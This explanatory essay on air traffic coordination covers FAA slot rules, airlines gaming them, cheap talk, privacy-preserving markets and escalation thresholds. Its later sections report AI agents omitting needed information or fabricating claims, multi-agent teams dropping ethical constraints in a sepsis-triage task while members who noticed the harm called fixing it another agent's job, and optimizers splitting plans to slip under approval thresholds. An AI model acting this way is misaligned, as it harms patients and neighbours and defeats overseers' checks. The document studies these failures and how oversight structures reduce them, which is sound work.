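The industry called this the double penalty. In a passage that Schummer and Vohra quote, the FAA acknowledged that airlines "would simply not send in information" that hurt them. A canceled flight lost its place in line, so reporting one early could give that place to a competitor. Ball and Vossen, in *Dynamic Slot Exchange Mechanisms in Air Traffic Management*, describe airlines withholding information because they feared helping rivals.

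The new rules were part of a program called collaborative decision making, which began prototype operations at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998. Under ration-by-schedule, the FAA ranks flights by their original scheduled arrival times. The flight due at 10:30 gets the 11:00 slot whether or not the airline reports the repair. The slot belongs to the airline, which can use it for another of its flights if it cancels that one.

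### How compression works

Ration-by-schedule removes the penalty for reporting a cancellation, but an airline with no other flight ready for the slot gains nothing by reporting one. A second procedure, compression, fills the slot with a competitor's flight and gives the reporting airline a later slot in exchange.

Suppose arrival slots at 10:00, 10:10, 10:20 and 10:30 belong to flights A1, B1, C1 and A2. Airline A cancels A1, and A2 can't arrive before 10:20. B1 and C1 can both arrive ten minutes early. Compression offers the earliest free slot first to its owner's flights and then to other airlines' flights.

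| Free slot, owned by A | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | A2 can't arrive in time, so B1 moves up from 10:10 |
| 10:10 | A2 still can't arrive in time, so C1 moves up from 10:20 |
| 10:20 | A2 moves up from 10:30 |
| 10:30 | No later flight needs the slot, so it stays empty |

Each time a competitor moves up, A takes the slot the competitor leaves. All three remaining flights land ten minutes earlier. If A had not reported the cancellation, the 10:00 slot would have gone unused and A2 would have landed at 10:30. A benefits only if it has a later flight that can use one of these slots. Without A2, A would lose nothing by reporting, but only B and C would gain.

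### What changed after 1998

Ball, Hoffman and colleagues (2000), in *Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management*, calculated that the airlines' new electronic messages let the FAA learn of cancellations an average of 48 minutes before scheduled departure, when it would otherwise have learned of the same cancellations 29 minutes after. This 77-minute gap assumes that the old system would have treated a flight as cancelled as soon as it missed its departure time. If the old system had waited two hours, which experts considered more realistic, the gap would have been 93 minutes.

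The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new rules from that of the new messages. Airlines could previously report a cancellation only by telephone or by substituting another flight, so they gained an easier way to report cancellations and a better incentive to do so at about the same time.

Forecasts of departure times improved too. On days with ground delay programs, the average error for flights to San Francisco fell from 28.8 minutes in January 1998 to 26.0 in June 1999. The errors had begun to shrink before the launch, but airlines had started sending data several months before it.

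In its first 18 months, compression reduced planned ground delay by an average of 12.7%, saving about 3.2 million minutes in total. Ball and colleagues estimate that airlines could have saved about half of those minutes under the old rules by rearranging their own flights.

Less planned ground delay doesn't necessarily mean that passengers arrived sooner. *Analysis of Demand Uncertainty Effects in Ground Delay Programs* (Ball, Vossen and Hoffman, 2001) describes two extreme possibilities. If the FAA planned as many arrivals as before, compression filled slots that would have stayed empty. If it planned fewer arrivals and the airport stayed equally busy, the main benefit was that aircraft waited on the ground instead of in the air. The paper does not establish which happened. The earlier study also measured how closely arrivals at San Francisco matched the planned flow. The match rose only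 from 92.3% to 92.8%, which was probably not statistically significant.

Airlines also benefited from sharing because they received the same data as the FAA's command center. On at least two occasions, United used the data to cancel 25% fewer flights ahead of a program than it normally would have.

### Ways to game the new rules

Schummer and Vohra proved that an airline can't gain under compression by misstating when its flights can arrive. A flight reported as arriving later than it can gets the same slot or a worse one, and a flight reported as arriving earlier gets the same slot or one it can't reach. They count an airline as better off only if at least one of its flights moves earlier and none moves later.

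Schummer and Vohra show, however, that an airline can sometimes gain by keeping a slot it can't use, for instance by hiding that it has cancelled the flight. *Which Plane Lands Last*, a Kellogg Insight article about their research, describes this as unlikely in practice.

Ration-by-schedule also gives airlines a reason to invent flights. An airline could list an early flight it never intends to operate, receive a slot for it, cancel it and move a real flight into the slot. A US Department of Transportation memo raised this concern in 1996. The trick is harder when airlines must publish their schedules long before they know which days will be stormy.

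Better rules can remove some of these opportunities but not all. Suppose a rule makes every swap that would help some airlines without hurting any, and never leaves an airline worse off than it started. Schummer and Abizada proved that an airline can sometimes game such a rule by delaying a flight on purpose, by misstating its delay costs or by withholding a free slot. In a swap, one airline compensates another with good slots, and a false report can change the terms.

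Their alternative gives up some beneficial swaps. Each slot has a fixed priority list of airlines, with its owner first. If the owner doesn't need the slot, it passes down the list. Each airline can then rearrange its flights among the slots it receives. Under this rule, an airline never gains by postponing news of a cancellation, and the postponement leaves every flight with the same slot or a later one. But an airline can sometimes gain by delaying a flight on purpose.

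### When talk is cheap

An airline's reports to the FAA affect which slots it gets, so the FAA can design rules that reward honesty. Many messages between control systems are not subject to such rules. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no resources and lying brings no penalty. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a receiver can learn from such messages when the sender's interests differ from the receiver's.

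Suppose region A has m flights to send through B, where m is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24. A knows m and B doesn't. A sends a message and B then reserves y places. B wants to reserve exactly as many as A needs, while A wants k extra places as a cushion. Their losses are

B's loss = (y − m)²

A's loss = (y − m − k)²

If B accepted every number as accurate, A would add k to the true figure. B would learn to subtract k, and A would then add more. B can therefore rely on rough numbers from A, but not exact ones.

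For example, with k = 2, B can trust A's report of whether it has fewer or more than 8 flights. B reserves the middle of the reported range, which is 4 places for "fewer" and 16 for "more." With exactly 8 flights, the best number for A is 10 places, which is equally far from 4 and 16. With fewer flights, 4 places is better for A, and with more, 16 is better, so A has no reason to lie. The table shows the most B can learn for different values of k.

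| Extra places A wants (k) | Ranges that A's messages can distinguish | Places B reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every number | Exactly what A needs |
| 1 | 0–4, 4–12, 12–24 | 2, 8 or 18 |
| 2 | 0–8, 8–24 | 4 or 16 |
| 3 | 0–6, 6–24 | 3 or 15 |
| 6 or more | None | 12 |

Each range is wider than the one below it by 4k, so large claims are the least informative. Once k reaches 6, a quarter of the full range, B does best to ignore A's messages.

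Crawford and Sobel's general result doesn't depend on squared losses. As long as the two sides' preferred actions always differ, cheap talk can only sort the possibilities into a limited number of ranges, and under fairly standard conditions, the larger the difference, the less the receiver can learn. Their model has only one exchange, but neighbors that deal with each other every day can keep a record of past exaggerations.

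### What AI agents leave out

Truthful agents can still cause problems by omitting information that others need. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), five AI agents, each with a private calendar, had to schedule a series of five meetings with three participants each. Making room for a meeting could mean moving an appointment, which carried a penalty that only the appointment's owner could see. The instructions told agents not to share exact penalties but allowed them to describe in words how difficult a change would be.

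When costs varied between appointments, agents running on GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model, mentioned their costs or constraints 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the other models. They revealed little about their calendars but had the highest avoidable costs and the most uneven split of the burden. If an agent doesn't mention that a change would be costly, the others can't take that into account. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less, yet it had the lowest avoidable costs and the fairest split, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the result.

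The contrast was starker among conventional scheduling programs. One that sent the organizer a complete list of costs scheduled every meeting, while a version of another that revealed almost nothing scheduled only 49%.

CalBench assumes truthful reporting, so it doesn't test whether agents would exaggerate how disruptive it would be to move an appointment in order to avoid moving it. AI agents can also make false claims without intending to mislead. Paliskara and colleagues observed fabrications, so a receiver can't assume every message is true.

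### Plans that rivals could exploit

An honest sender may still have good reasons to keep its plans private. If A announces that it will ask B for ten places at 3 p.m., region C can ask for them first. *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (2014) points out that an airline's slot requests reveal the routes it intends to fly. *Airline Disruption Management with Delay Ledgers* (Chin, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) adds that the exact cost of delaying each flight could reveal sensitive business practices.

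One response is a market that uses this information without publishing it. Mehta and Vazirani (2013), in *An Incentive Compatible, Efficient Market for Air Traffic Flow Management*, propose letting airlines pay the FAA to reduce delays to particular flights. They set prices so that each airline does best by reporting its true values, whatever the others report. In effect, each airline pays for the delay it causes others, much like the taxes proposed for distributed controllers.

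However, airlines have resisted cash markets. Schummer and Vohra explain that such markets could price out flights to small communities and encourage airlines to hold slots for resale. Bids would also reveal what a slot is worth to each airline.

Other designs replace cash with credits. *Privacy Preserving Mechanisms for Coordinating Airspace Usage in Advanced Air Mobility* (2024) proposes giving each air taxi a budget of credits to spend on airspace, without showing it the others' routes or valuations. A limited budget discourages exaggeration because credits spent on one request aren't available for the next. *Regulation Zero 2* (2026) describes a similar market for airline slots, designed by Schuetz and colleagues, that keeps airlines' preferences private. In *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (2025), by Im, Clarke and colleagues, managers of neighboring airspace sectors trade tokens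 until they agree on a reroute, so a manager has to spend tokens to keep insisting on its favorite option. The method assumes that everyone follows the protocol and that a regulator can see operating costs.

Cryptography can keep the inputs secret even from the market's operator. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (2024) considers using it to sequence flights and notes that assigning slots may take several minutes, which would be fast enough for a program that starts hours later. But encryption doesn't stop participants from submitting false numbers, so the market still needs rules that make honesty worthwhile.

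### A market with rough priorities

Chin and colleagues' Delay Ledger lets airlines swap slots after sharing only whether each flight has high, medium or low priority. In each round, one airline acts as coordinator and rearranges everybody's flights to reduce its own costs. It may not delay another airline's high- or medium-priority flights any further. It may delay low-priority ones if

7·G_high + 3·G_medium ≥ 3·L_low

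G_high and G_medium are how many minutes earlier that airline's high- and medium-priority flights move, and L_low is how many minutes of delay are added to its low-priority flights. In the simulations, a minute of delay cost at least 7 for a high-priority flight, more than 3 for a medium-priority one and at most 3 for a low-priority one. The rule therefore guarantees that an airline that labels its flights honestly doesn't lose.

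An airline that exaggerates a flight's priority can end up worse off. If a high-priority flight moves 10 minutes earlier, the rule counts a gain of 70 and allows up to 23 minutes of delay to a low-priority flight. If the first flight is really worth only 3 a minute, the airline gains 30 and may lose as much as 69.

An airline that labels all its flights high avoids this risk, because the coordinator can't delay any of them. But it will probably get fewer turns as coordinator, because each turn goes to the airline that has accepted the most extra delay on average. In a simulation of 30 days with eight US airlines, coordinators reduced their costs by 30% to 81%, depending on the airline, while other participants saved 8% to 11%. Chin and colleagues say the design encourages truthful participation, but they don't prove it, and the simulation used random values for the cost of each flight's delay.

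### Choosing a remedy

Region B could adapt the ground delay rules to its 12 free places. If it divided them according to the regions' published schedules instead of their requests, A would gain nothing by claiming 20 flights. If C couldn't fill all its places this hour, it could trade the spare ones to A for places in the next hour, which would give C a reason to report them. This remedy works only if B controls something its neighbors want. It wouldn't help a utility get honest forecasts from buildings unless the utility could offer something in return, such as a lower price.

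Audits are useful when later events can confirm or disprove a message. Schummer and Vohra note that the FAA would eventually discover a falsely early arrival time, because the flight would miss its slot. Forecasts are harder to check, since a single day can't disprove a claim that flights were 70% likely. B could instead score A's forecasts over many days and deduct

(p − x)²

points each time, where p is the probability that A announced and x is 1 if the flights came and 0 if they didn't. If the true chance is 30%, A loses 0.21 points on average by announcing 30% and 0.37 by announcing 70%. The truth always gives the smallest expected loss, but the points have to affect something A values, such as its priority for places.

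If B checks only some requests, the penalty for a false claim has to be larger than the gain from it. If each place that A obtains by a false claim saves it 8 minutes, and B checks one request in four, the penalty must be worth more than 32 minutes per place. Audits can't settle claims about how much harm a delay would have done, because nothing that happens later reveals it.

A message that describes only the effect at the boundary avoids many of these problems. "Ten aircraft from the west between 3 p.m. and 4 p.m." reveals no airline's costs and little about its routes, and B can check it by counting aircraft. This is enough for a notice, but if A and C want the same places, B also needs some idea of which region would lose more by waiting. Each region could label its requests as high or low priority, with a fixed number of high-priority labels per month. If A used one on a minor delay,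 it would have one fewer for serious delays.

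## Escalation: when someone with a wider view should decide

Regions A and C may both mark flights for the same hour as high priority, which leaves B to choose between neighbors whose needs it can't compare. One of them may also refuse to wait. In either case, the regions can escalate the decision to a coordinator that sees all of them. But no coordinator has time to review every small change, so the regions need a rule for which decisions to escalate.

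### The FAA's rules for traffic restrictions

The FAA has such a rule in Order JO 7210.3, its manual for running air traffic facilities. If region A wanted to reroute its ten flights through B, its traffic managers would have to follow these steps:

1. Use the least restrictive method available, to minimize delay.
2. Consider measures inside A before asking anything of another facility.
3. Tell the command center what the constraint is, what A has done or considered internally, what help it needs and how the plan may affect the wider system.
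4. Be ready to discuss the plan with the command center and B before it takes effect.
5. Wait for a decision. The command center confers with the affected facilities where necessary, and it must record its reasons if it refuses.
6. Monitor the measure, adjust or cancel it as needed, and afterward record any known negative effects.

Under these rules, A could not go ahead after only notifying B, because the command center must approve nearly all measures between regional centers. A could hold departures within its own area on its own authority if the delays stayed under 15 minutes. The 10-minute holds in the two-region example would qualify.

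The main exception is miles-in-trail spacing. If B is overloaded, it can ask A to hand over aircraft at wider intervals, and A then has to slow or hold some of them. The table shows how the requirements grow with the distance.

| Request | Who decides | What the requesting facility must do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 miles | The two facilities, or the command center if they disagree | Notify the other facility, log the reasons and any negative effects, and end the restriction within four hours |
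| More than 10 miles | The command center | Supply the information in step 3 |
| 25 miles or more | The command center | Also share a traffic picture showing the constrained area and the affected flights |
| 40 miles or more | The command center, after a conference | Also give its own general manager the reason |

Whatever the distance, a facility must coordinate with the command center if it expects delays of 15 minutes or more.

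The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) contains the same figures except for the 40-mile rule, which is newer. The FAA's *Explanation of Changes* for the 2026 edition lists no revision to this part of the order. An earlier revision required facilities to include the name of the traffic picture when logging a 25-mile request. Facilities had been leaving it out, which led to additional coordination, according to the FAA's *TMIs OF 25 MIT OR GREATER*.

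Distance alone is a poor measure of the burden because the delay also depends on how many aircraft want to use the route. In a stream moving at 480 nautical miles an hour, a 10-mile gap lets 48 aircraft through each hour, a 25-mile gap about 19 and a 40-mile gap 12. If 60 aircraft an hour want to use a route with a 10-mile restriction, the queue grows by 12 every hour. An aircraft that arrives after one hour waits 15 minutes, and one that arrives after four hours waits an hour. On a route with 12 aircraft an hour, a 25-mile restriction would delay hardly any of them. The 10-mile rule would leave the busy route to the two facilities, but the 15-minute rule covers it. The four-hour limit keeps such a queue from growing all day.

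### Europe's Network Manager

Europe divides this authority differently. National providers control their own airspace, and Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organization, acts as Network Manager for the continent. When staff at a control center expect too many flights in one of their sectors, they work out how many it can take per hour and ask the Network Manager to apply that limit. The Network Manager's computers then assign each affected flight a takeoff slot, normally a window from 5 minutes before the calculated time to 10 minutes after. A flight that crosses several restricted sectors gets its slot from the restriction that delays it most.

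In this arrangement, B would report its limit of 20 flights, and the Network Manager would spread the excess over later hours. A wouldn't need to estimate B's load. Nor would it need to send a separate notice, because airlines file their flight plans with a central European system, which updates the expected traffic in B when a route changes.

The European approach lets the facility that knows the most about the burden decide first. It also gives that facility some reason to state a low limit, since the delay falls largely on flights from elsewhere. The US command center can refuse a facility's request outright, but it has to judge the facility's workload from a distance.

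### What SMART adds to the chain

SMART, the FAA's AI-supported planning tool, now contributes to these decisions. It recommends routes and departure times before flights leave and, according to the FAA, updates its forecasts and recommendations as conditions change. The FAA also describes a companion system, FMDS, which managers at the command center will use to adjust schedules and flight paths.

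The FAA began using SMART on September 21, 2026, for flights at the three main Washington-area airports, seven weeks before it announced the national extension. BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reports that controllers still make the final decision. Specialists and local managers review the recommendations first, so a person can stop a bad reroute at several points.

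The controllers' union objects that the FAA did not consult it on the design, testing or implementation of the system. This matters for side effects because controllers in the receiving sectors are most likely to know when a reroute that looks efficient on a national map would be hard to handle. BigGo Finance adds that 25 lawmakers asked the agency to pause the deployment and that House Democrats took the matter to the Government Accountability Office. Pope notes that the FAA's November announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about staff training. Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that other critics say the project won't solve the bigger problems in air traffic control.

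SMART's 180 reroutes reportedly saved 1,800 minutes in total, but that figure doesn't reflect the added load on receiving sectors. If each excess flight added 30 minutes of delay, as in the two-region example, 60 flights entering full sectors would cancel the savings. The actual number of such flights may be close to zero, since SMART accounts for traffic volumes and staffing. The FAA could settle the question by publishing aircraft counts for the receiving sectors.

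Pope's account of the announcement also has no figure for how many recommendations local managers rejected. That figure would help too, but it could be hard to interpret. If managers accepted every recommendation, the advice might have been excellent, or the managers might have had too little time or information to question it.

### Problems that nobody reports

Air traffic rules depend on somebody recognizing a problem and raising it. Experiments with teams of AI agents suggest that this doesn't always happen. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software company. The teams were better at reaching business goals but behaved less ethically. Agents working on narrow parts of a problem dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole, and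 well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. People who rated a sample of the results without knowing which setup had produced them found the same gap.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In their main test, teams of agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts, and eight coder agents wrote one each. The researchers scored the program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

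The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, half of the 28 with sepsis. Meeting the 95% target means catching 27 of them, which costs at least $1,445 per patient on average. Every program therefore reflected a choice between patients' safety and cost.

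The table shows each setup's gain over an ordinary team running on the same model, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination about 30 times.

| Claude model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 54 | 79 | 54 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 16 | 23 | 16 | 29 |
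| Opus 4.6 | 35 | −3 | 38 | 7 | 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 5 | 19 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 11 | 11 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap between a single agent and a team, so better models did not remove the problem. The safety lead was one of the coders, who was also responsible for making sure the finished program was safe and had the authority to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document, a specification for the whole system, before dividing up the work. Only using both reliably brought teams back to the range of single agents.

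The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had an AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether anyone tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Members of ordinary teams did these things less often than single agents. Sometimes they noticed the harm but said that fixing it was another agent's job or wasn't necessary. In a statistical model that accounted for the three behaviors, the gap shrank by 84%. This doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them at random.

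### A duty to report and the power to act

Srinivasan and colleagues instructed coders to report any safety concern to the manager, who would then decide what to do. This did not close the gap on the sepsis task. A likely reason is that, on average across the models, somebody noticed the harm in only 27% of the ordinary teams' runs, and an instruction to report concerns doesn't help when nobody notices the problem. The manager also couldn't edit the team's files, only read them. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole system didn't close the gap either, nor did having agents review one another's work.

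The safety lead differed in having both a duty to check the whole system and the power to change it. The document seems to have worked differently. It made agents more cautious when writing their own parts, but did not lead them to test more often.

A second task gave weaker support for this explanation. Agents built a program that recommended 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of them misinformation. The gap was 3 percentage points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models. Averaged over all the models, the lead alone raised the safety score by only 1.5 points, the document by 5.3, and the two together by 8.5. Testing, noticing and fixing explained little of the difference. In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some with unethical requests. An independent ethics lead raised the score of Opus 4.1 teams above that of a single agent.

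All of these agents were Claude models working toward shared goals, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard. A safer program also treats more patients and costs more, so having a lead doesn't remove the conflict between the goals.

Separately owned optimizers have an even stronger reason than these coders to stay within their own tasks. Region A's software isn't responsible for checking B's airspace and can't change B's plan. The command center has some of the advantages of a safety lead, because it sees the national flow and can refuse a reroute. A published limit, such as "no more than two extra flights into B without approval," would resemble the safety document and make A more cautious even when nobody at the command center was looking.

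### Oversight of a negotiation

A coordinator can leave the final decision to others. In the token-trading scheme Im and colleagues propose for rerouting flights, neighboring centers negotiate the decision among themselves, and a central authority changes the conditions of the negotiation if it goes badly.

The simulated case has three real neighbors, the Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta centers, and 30 flights that cross all three. Each flight has five possible paths, which makes about 9 × 10²⁰ combinations. In round r, center i proposes the combination o that minimizes

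(1/r) · J_i(o) + Σ_j w_j · J_j(o)

where J_j(o) is the congestion in center j. The authority sets the weights w_j, which add up to (r − 1)/r. In the first round they are all zero, so each center considers only its own congestion. By the fourth round, the weighted congestion of all three centers makes up three quarters of the formula.

The centers then trade tokens until they agree on one of the proposals. If the agreement would take more tokens than a center has, the authority starts another round and raises the weight that every new proposal gives to that center's congestion.

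A tax setting, κ, determines how much influence the authority has. A high κ makes each token worth less, so centers need more tokens to reach a deal, run short more often and go through more rounds. Im and colleagues prove that the process ends within κ · B rounds (rounded up), where B is the most that the choice of paths can change any center's congestion.

Token budgets and tax settings varied across 10,000 trials. When tokens were worth the most, 98% of the negotiations ended in the first round, before the authority had any effect. When tokens were worth the least, the final plan had less total congestion than the first-round plan in 90% of trials and divided it more evenly in 79%. With the strongest oversight, the results came close to a central planner's. The median trial took 4 seconds to compute, and 95% took less than about 49 seconds.

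Every trial used the same flights and path options, so the evidence is narrower than the number of trials suggests. The times also leave out communication between the centers. Still, the approach suggests a compromise for regions that won't accept orders from a coordinator but would accept gradually giving more weight to their neighbors' congestion.

### Waiting for the coordinator

At equal odds in the two-region example, escalation, like asking B directly, is worthwhile only if it adds less than 16 minutes. How long it takes depends largely on how many other cases the coordinator has.

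Suppose the coordinator needs an average of 3 minutes per case and can handle 20 an hour. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, the standard queueing model gives an average time from referral to answer of

60 / (20 − λ) minutes

where λ is the number of cases per hour. The table shows what happens as λ rises.

| Cases per hour | Average time to an answer | Chance of an answer within 15 minutes | Waiting that one more case adds for others |
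|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 92% | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 15 minutes | 63% | 60 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 39% | 270 minutes |

Escalation thus has side effects of its own. If each answer saves 16 minutes and each region considers only the wait for its own case, the regions will keep referring cases until there are about 16 an hour. If they also counted the delay each referral causes for others, they would stop at about 11 an hour. A coordinator could correct the excess by publishing its current waiting time and raising the threshold for referrals as the queue grows.

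### False alarms and outages

More referrals can also mean less attention to each. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 plans would seriously burden a neighbor. A sensitive alarm flags 18 of them but also 98 harmless plans, so only about one alert in six is real. A stricter alarm flags 14 of them and 20 harmless plans, so about two alerts in five are real.

The sensitive alarm is better if the coordinator examines every alert. But after enough false alarms, the coordinator may start to approve plans without looking at them. If it properly examines fewer than 78% of the sensitive alarm's alerts but all of the stricter alarm's, the stricter alarm prevents more harm. Designers choosing an alarm therefore need to measure both its detection rate and how people respond to it after months of use.

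The coordinator can also fail, so A needs a rule for when no answer arrives. Under "go ahead unless refused", A would treat an outage as approval for everything. If B is equally likely to be busy or quiet, A would do best to give notice and send all ten flights. But silence from the coordinator may make it more likely that B is busy, because a storm that fills B's airspace is likely to keep the coordinator busy too. If the coordinator fails to answer on 20% of B's busy days and 5% of its quiet ones, then after a silence the chance that B is busy rises from 50% to 80%. That is above the 67% limit for giving notice, so A should send two flights and hold the rest.

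A flaw in a central tool that serves all 22 centers could produce bad recommendations across the country at once, while an error in one region's own traffic forecast may stay local. Local managers offer some protection if they can refuse a recommendation and have their own data to compare it with.

### Setting a threshold

The two-region example can show how large a plan should be before A refers it. Let n be the number of flights beyond the two that always fit, up to ten, and let p be the chance that B is busy. If A would otherwise send the flights with notice, a coordinator's answer saves 4 minutes per flight on busy days, because each flight would have added 12 minutes in B and holding it adds only 8 in A. If A would otherwise hold the flights, the answer saves 8 minutes per flight on quiet days. The expected saving is therefore

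n · min(4p, 8(1 − p))

and A should escalate when this is more than the time the referral adds. The table gives the smallest n for which that is true.

| Chance that B is busy | Referral adds 6 minutes | Referral adds 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | Never |
| 25% | 7 flights | Never |
| 50% | 4 flights | 8 flights |
| 67% | 3 flights | 6 flights |
| 90% | 8 flights | Never |

Whether to escalate depends on uncertainty as well as size. When A is nearly sure whether B is quiet or busy, it can choose well without help. Such an estimate deserves less trust when a region faces an unfamiliar kind of storm, because the region's records may contain nothing similar.

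The threshold should be higher for plans that A can easily reverse. Suppose A can cancel a reroute before the flights depart, at a loss of 1 minute per flight, and B can report in time that it is full. At equal odds, advance approval for eight flights would save only 4 minutes instead of 16, so a 6-minute referral would not be worthwhile. A could start the reroute, monitor B's response and cancel if necessary. A mostly loses that option once the aircraft are in the air. Some harm also can't be measured in minutes. A plan that might leave controllers unable to keep aircraft safely apart should go to a person with authority over both regions, even if the risk is small and the queue is long.

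Time also limits escalation. If the flights reach B in 15 minutes and the coordinator has 18 cases an hour, A will probably get no answer before they arrive. A then has to refer the plan earlier or use a rule agreed in advance. The FAA lets the command center suspend the procedures for restrictions of 10 miles or less at any time, which gives it some room to adapt when conditions change.

The trigger for escalation should be something the optimizer can measure. A can't reliably apply the rule "Escalate if the plan would overload B" because it doesn't have B's traffic count, and the sepsis teams suggest that agents rarely notice harm outside their own tasks. The FAA's thresholds mostly use quantities the requesting facility already knows, such as the distance between aircraft and the length of the restriction. A's equivalent would be the number of flights crossing into B.

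An optimizer may learn to get around a fixed threshold. If plans for more than two flights need approval and approval takes time, A's software may learn to send five separate plans for two flights each. Several regions can also overload B together while each stays under the limit, as happened when six regions sent two flights apiece. The limit should therefore apply to the total number of flights entering B from all its neighbors over a period of hours, and someone has to keep that total. The FAA requires facilities to log even the small restrictions they agree on between themselves, and the command center maintains a database of miles-in-trail restrictions, so the center can look for burdens that don't show up in any single request.
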